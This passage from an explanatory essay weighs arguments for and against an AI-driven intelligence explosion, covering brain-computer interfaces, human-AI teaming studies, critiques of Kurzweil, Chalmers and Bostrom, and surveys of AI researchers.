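Even the universal gain might not speed up progress. Sustaining Moore's law required a research workforce that doubled every ten years. If tripling the number of exceptionally able people also tripled research effort, which is a generous assumption, it would cover about 15 years of that growth, but the next generation would take 25 years to arrive.

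### Amplifying the mind with machines

Enhancing human intelligence with devices avoids the wait for children to grow up. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge proposed this in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which popularized the word "Singularity". He called the use of computers to extend human thinking "intelligence amplification", and expected it to be an easier road to superhuman intelligence than AI because it starts from minds that already work. He thought a person with a doctorate and a good computer could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

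In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil forecasts that in the 2030s people will begin to think partly with remote computers, and that by 2045 their intelligence will have grown a millionfold. Microscopic robots in the brain's blood vessels would link the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, to those computers, but nobody has built such a robot.

Existing brain-computer interfaces mostly restore lost abilities. The company Neuralink implants a chip with 1,024 electrodes on thin threads in the part of the brain that controls movement. The electrodes record electrical activity while the patient imagines moving a hand, and software translates the signals into cursor movements. Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed below the shoulders, received the implant in January 2024 and learned to control a cursor at about 8 bits per second. That was a record for such devices,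 but an able-bodied person with a mouse manages about 10 bits per second. By September 2025, twelve people had received the implant.

Other devices turn attempted speech into text. In 2024 researchers at the University of California, Davis, reported on a man with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles. Their system used 256 electrodes and recognised 97.5 percent of his intended words, at about 32 words a minute. A Stanford team had reached 62 words a minute a year earlier, with far more errors. Ordinary conversation runs at about 150 words a minute. This is an enormous gain for the patients, but it would give a healthy person nothing that a keyboard or microphone doesn't already provide.

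One experiment did try to improve thinking itself. Robert Hampson and colleagues (2018) worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. They recorded activity in the hippocampus, a region needed for memory, while the patients memorised pictures, then stimulated it with patterns calculated from each patient's own successful attempts. Recall improved by about a third. Many of the patients already had poor memory, so the stimulation may have acted more like iodine for a deficient child, correcting a deficit, than like an enhancement that would work for everyone.

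Better electrodes might not remove the main obstacle. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2024 that people act on only about 10 bits of information per second, whether they are typing, playing a video game or solving a Rubik's cube, although their senses take in around a billion. If thinking is that slow, most of a faster connection's capacity would go unused.

### Whether the person or the machine improves

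Taking the machine away would show whether the person's own intelligence had improved. Someone who learned to reason better with a computer's help would still reason better without it, but someone who only passed on the computer's answers would lose the gain. Stimulation improved the memory of Hampson's patients, but their own brains stored the pictures. In Vinge's example of a person with a doctorate and a workstation, the workstation does a growing part of the work.

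Chess shows what can happen to such a partnership as one side improves. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament that allowed any combination of people and programs, beating teams that included grandmasters. The amateurs were good at deciding which program to trust in each position. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little, and a weak player who overrules the program makes the team worse.

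Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments in which people worked with AI and found that, on average, the pairs did worse than the better partner alone. Pairs tended to gain when the person was better at the task than the AI, and to lose when the AI was better. Most of the experiments tested decisions, such as spotting fake reviews. Pairs did better at creating content, so people may have more to add in research. But AI improves with every new model, while people's abilities stay about the same.

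Kurzweil accepts this imbalance, since he expects only the artificial part of a merged mind to grow. Human intelligence could then accelerate only as much as the attached machines did, under the same conditions as AI. If a person had to take part in every step, the brain's share of the work would also limit the overall speed-up. Giving that share to the machine would remove this limit, but the person would no longer be contributing to the thinking.

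## Why critics call the step a leap of faith

Critics who call the step from faster computers to accelerating intelligence a leap of faith may mean that the argument lacks a premise, that its evidence is of the wrong kind, or that its supporters believe it because they want to. Supporters could answer the first complaint by supplying the premise and the second by finding better evidence. The third would not show that the claim is false, since people can believe a true claim for bad reasons.

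### The missing premise

The first complaint is a fair criticism of Good, who never explained why later machines should take less time to design or bring larger improvements. It is less fair to his successors, because Chalmers explicitly stated the missing premise as his proportionality thesis, and economists have since turned it into a condition on research returns. One can still reject the premise.

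The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci objected to Chalmers's version on different grounds. Writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he described a talk in which Chalmers attached "absent defeaters" to every premise and to the conclusion. A prediction that something will happen unless something prevents it would be empty. Pigliucci also complained that Chalmers would not define his levels of AI.

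In his 2010 paper, however, Chalmers counts something as a defeater only if it stops intelligent systems from using an ability they have, as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest might. If diminishing returns set in early, the machines would lack the ability to design much better successors, so the premise would be false rather than defeated. But Chalmers admits that a shortage of resources could count either as a defeater or as a lack of ability, so a supporter could still blame a failed prediction on too few chips.

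### Trends without a mechanism

The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in 2008 that being able to picture a future is no evidence that it is likely, and gave domed cities and commuting by jet pack as examples. Kurzweil does offer evidence for his forecast, but much of it consists of trends, which can stop.

Adam Becker (2025), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a chapter of *More Everything Forever*, gives the example of the human speed record. For thousands of years nobody could reliably travel faster than a horse, at about 35 miles per hour. Trains, cars, aircraft and rockets then raised the record exponentially, each taking over from the one before, as Kurzweil's paradigms are supposed to do. In May 1969 the crew of Apollo 10 reached 24,816 miles per hour. Nobody had gone faster when Becker wrote, because no new technology had made higher speeds affordable. Becker adds that Moore's law was a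 decision rather than a law of nature, since chip companies chose to keep paying for it.

The historian Michael Bess tries to show that Kurzweil's trend leads to absurdity. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, he starts from Kurzweil's claim that the twentieth century amounted to 20 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. Kurzweil expected the next century's worth of change to take 14 years and the one after that seven. Bess keeps halving the time, and after about 27 years that much change takes eight hours.

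But if the times kept halving, progress would become infinite within a finite time, which Kurzweil's general rule does not imply. Under that rule, if the rate of progress doubles every decade, successive portions take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. The eight-hour portion doesn't arrive until the 2140s, though even that is hard to believe.

Bess and Becker both stress that all real exponential growth ends. Bess's example is a nuclear chain reaction, which stops when it has used up its fuel or blown it apart. But the reaction in a bomb can destroy a city even though it lasts only microseconds, so the objection leaves open that Premise 5 could be true for long enough to matter before it fails.

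Critics rely on trends too. Becker quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who warned in 2024 that another "AI winter" might be near because earlier booms had ended in one. Progress instead sped up over the next two years.

### Who has to prove what

Thorstad makes the most systematic case that the evidence is inadequate. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, which appeared online in 2024, he grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes the claim that a long period of exponential or hyperbolic growth would follow, leaving machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. A thousandfold gain would take almost 350 years at 2 percent growth a year, but only 17.9 months in Bostrom's hyperbolic model, in which intelligence becomes infinite at 18 months.

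Thorstad considers this claim extraordinary, by which he means that it is unlikely before one looks at the evidence. Its supporters therefore have to provide strong evidence. They can't just show that such growth is physically possible or that nothing has ruled it out.

Chalmers thinks opponents should specify which obstacle would prevent an explosion, and supporters should argue that there is no such obstacle. He calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but thinks there is a reasonable initial case that some abilities will explode unless something prevents it. He also told Becker that claims of exponential growth "aren't especially extraordinary" in technology. That is true of growth with a constant doubling time, such as the hardware trend he had in mind, but growth with a shrinking doubling time is much rarer. World population growth is one of the few possible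 examples, and it stopped accelerating in the 1960s.

This dispute is hard to settle because people who agree on every measurement can still reach opposite conclusions if they started with different probabilities. To use invented numbers, suppose a new finding is ten times as likely if an intelligence explosion is coming as if it isn't. Someone who began with a probability of 1 percent should raise it to about 9 percent, and someone who began at 20 percent should raise it to about 71 percent. Neither can check their starting point against past cases, because there has never been an intelligence explosion.

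Kurzweil replies that sceptics extrapolate too. In a passage that Becker quotes, he writes that people intuitively assume the current rate of progress will continue. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes an unchanged pace by default, and METR's estimate that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before also counts against that assumption. But Kurzweil's reply doesn't answer Thorstad, who predicts only that fast growth will slow down before intelligence has risen by many orders of magnitude. One year of fast growth can't refute that prediction, and Ord's theorem implies that no amount of data could establish that growth will become infinite at a finite date.

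The right standard also depends on whether one is deciding what to believe or what to do. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers argues that even a 1 percent chance of a singularity within a century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it. Thorstad agrees that the probability matters for policy. He thinks, for example, that proposals to share AI companies' windfall profits would still be important without an intelligence explosion, but less urgent.

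### Thorstad's reasons and the newer evidence

Thorstad gives four further reasons for doubt. The first is that good ideas get harder to find because the easiest are found first. In the 1950s, US regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. He argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty because it comes from the problems rather than from whoever works on them.

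Newer evidence doesn't contradict this observation, but it weakens the conclusion. Research can speed up even as it gets harder if the supply of researchers grows faster than the difficulty, and the central estimates for AI software fall on both sides of that threshold. Thorstad himself notes that some models of an intelligence explosion already include rising difficulty, so showing that difficulty rises can't settle the question.

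Thorstad's second reason is bottlenecks: the slowest part of a process limits how fast the whole can go. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 has strengthened this point more than any other. AI agents turned out to be much better at carrying out research than at judging what research is worth doing, and many of the largest gains in algorithms seem to have depended on large experiments. But he goes too far in concluding that a single bottleneck would "halt" an intelligence explosion. Even if a tenth of a process can't speed up, as in his example, the whole can still become up to ten times as fast.

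The third reason is physical limits. Thorstad points out that transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that densely packed chips overheat, and that chip factories cost billions of dollars. These constraints now seem less important in the short run. Computing per dollar has continued to grow exponentially, partly through less precise arithmetic. An intelligence explosion driven by software would not need better chips, although physical limits would still determine where it ended.

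The last reason is that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing behind it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, a 33-million-fold increase, but Thorstad doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He relies on the roughly linear gains that Thompson and colleagues found in chess, weather forecasting and other fields. He invites anyone who rejects these measures to propose another that has grown exponentially, and writes that nobody has yet offered a plausible one.

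METR's time horizon, first published in 2025, is now a candidate for such a measure, though Lewis disputes that hours of human work are a sensible unit of intelligence. The challenge is also a weak test, because whether progress looks exponential depends on the scale used. Computing still has diminishing returns, but better algorithms have partly offset them.

### Thorstad against Chalmers and Bostrom

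Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. Sceptics can accept that proportionality held then but deny that it would hold through a long series of improvements. Thorstad adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines. Some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was and still could not have designed a computer.

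Both objections are sound. METR's assessment of Anthropic is far better evidence than the comparison with Turing, but it covers one company over about a year, so the first objection applies to it too.

Bostrom argued that recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving a system, might stay low. Thorstad finds three of Bostrom's reasons plausible but insufficient. Engineers could quickly improve the first brain emulation, train a system on far more text, or run it on more hardware, but Thorstad thinks none of this suggests a long explosion. Bostrom's example of more text is the Library of Congress, which humanity already has. Thorstad thinks two other reasons, a single brilliant programming insight and a sudden shift to general reasoning, only restate the hope that an explosion will happen.

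The final disagreement is about the history of computing. Bostrom supposed that computer systems had doubled in capability every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Recalcitrance would then be inversely proportional to capability, and growth would become hyperbolic once the systems supplied the effort themselves. Thorstad replies that the effort behind Moore's law rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, and that intelligence grew more slowly than hardware. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

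The 18-fold increase doesn't support this conclusion by itself. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for each unit of improvement, not for each doubling. By Becker's figures, the number of transistors per chip grew about two-million-fold while the effort grew 18-fold, so the effort per added transistor fell more than 100,000-fold. If intelligence were proportional to the number of transistors, Bostrom's equation would still give singular growth. Thorstad's argument therefore depends on his other point, which is much harder to dispute, that intelligence is not proportional to hardware.

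Even a complete refutation of Chalmers and Bostrom would not refute later arguments. Eth and Davidson's 2025 argument relies on estimates of research returns rather than on Turing or Moore's law.

### Hope and religion

The philosopher John Gray wrote that the Singularity "echoes apocalyptic myths" in which one event transforms the world. Bess compares Kurzweil with Hegel and with Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit who believed evolution was moving towards a final spiritual union. He argues that all three treat history as a process with a built-in goal. He calls such visions "grounded in faith rather than empirical observation", because nobody can step outside history to check whether it has a goal.

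Becker thinks the Singularity's main attraction is the end of death, a hope that is personal for Kurzweil. Kurzweil's father died in 1970, aged 57, and Kurzweil has kept fifty boxes of his father's belongings so that a future AI can recreate him. Becker also thinks that calling a technology inevitable conveniently relieves its makers of responsibility for it.

None of this shows that the claim is false. People who fear an intelligence explosion use the same arguments as people who hope for one, and some have changed sides. In 2001 Yudkowsky called reaching the Singularity as fast as possible "the Interim Meaning of Life", according to Thorstad, but he later came to fear it. Ord reported a figure for groups of AI agents that made an explosion seem more likely, although he had hoped for the opposite.

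Motives matter more when a claim depends on someone's unchecked judgment, such as a choice of milestones or a date. Kurzweil correctly predicted in 1990 that a computer would beat the best human chess player by 2000. But Becker reports that in 2009 Kurzweil expected technology to restore him to a biological age of 40 by 2024. Kurzweil has rated his predictions as 86 percent accurate, while some independent estimates are much lower. This record is a good reason to discount his dates, but not measurements that other people can repeat.

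The comparison with religion fits some of Kurzweil's claims better than others. No observation could refute his idea that intelligence is destined to fill the universe. But researchers can test premise 5 by measuring the time between improvements, and they may find that it is getting longer.

### What AI researchers believe

In 2017 Katja Grace and colleagues published a survey of researchers who had presented papers at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. One question was about the argument that technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years if AI did nearly all research and development. Of those who answered, 12 percent thought it "quite likely" that the argument was broadly correct, 17 percent "likely" and 21 percent "about even". The other half were sceptical, with 24 percent choosing "unlikely" and 26 percent "quite unlikely", but the survey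 took place before large language models existed.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits.

| View | Interviews, out of 25 |
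|---|---|
| Automated AI research is among the most severe and urgent AI risks | 20 |
| Technical constraints cast doubt on explosive growth | 16 |
| Having good research ideas is a different skill from carrying them out, and often a harder one to automate | 15 |
| Computing power could be a limit | 11 |
| Data could be a limit | 5 |

Almost everyone accepted that recursive self-improvement was possible, though the paper reports one exception in one passage and two in another. People could accept the possibility and still seriously doubt an explosion, as the second row shows. The first row is about risk, not probability, and a person can consider a danger urgent while thinking it unlikely.

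Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their work, while academics more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas. Participants gave Field and colleagues several explanations for this difference. Company researchers had themselves seen earlier objections fail. Academics described a culture of scepticism, formed by decades of broken promises, in which talk of an intelligence explosion could make someone look like a crackpot. Believers also tend to leave universities for the companies, and companies that need investors have a reason to exaggerate.

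The counts don't show what AI researchers in general think. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 14 percent took part. They found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. One author identified the themes alone, and an AI model, Claude, sorted the participants' positions for the charts. The results also can't show that opinion has shifted since 2017, because the two studies had different participants and questions.

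Statements by company leaders are even weaker evidence. In July 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "we are now in the singularity", but he described it as one continuous exponential without a tipping point and did not claim that doubling times keep getting shorter.

Opinions are more useful when they come with reasons that others can check. Company researchers may know of unpublished results. Some participants also named observations that would change their minds. One participant told Field and colleagues that if METR's trend was real, AI might be about five doublings away from tasks that take a person 40 hours. The best time horizon then was a little over two hours. By February 2026 it was about 12 hours, so more than half of the needed doublings had occurred.
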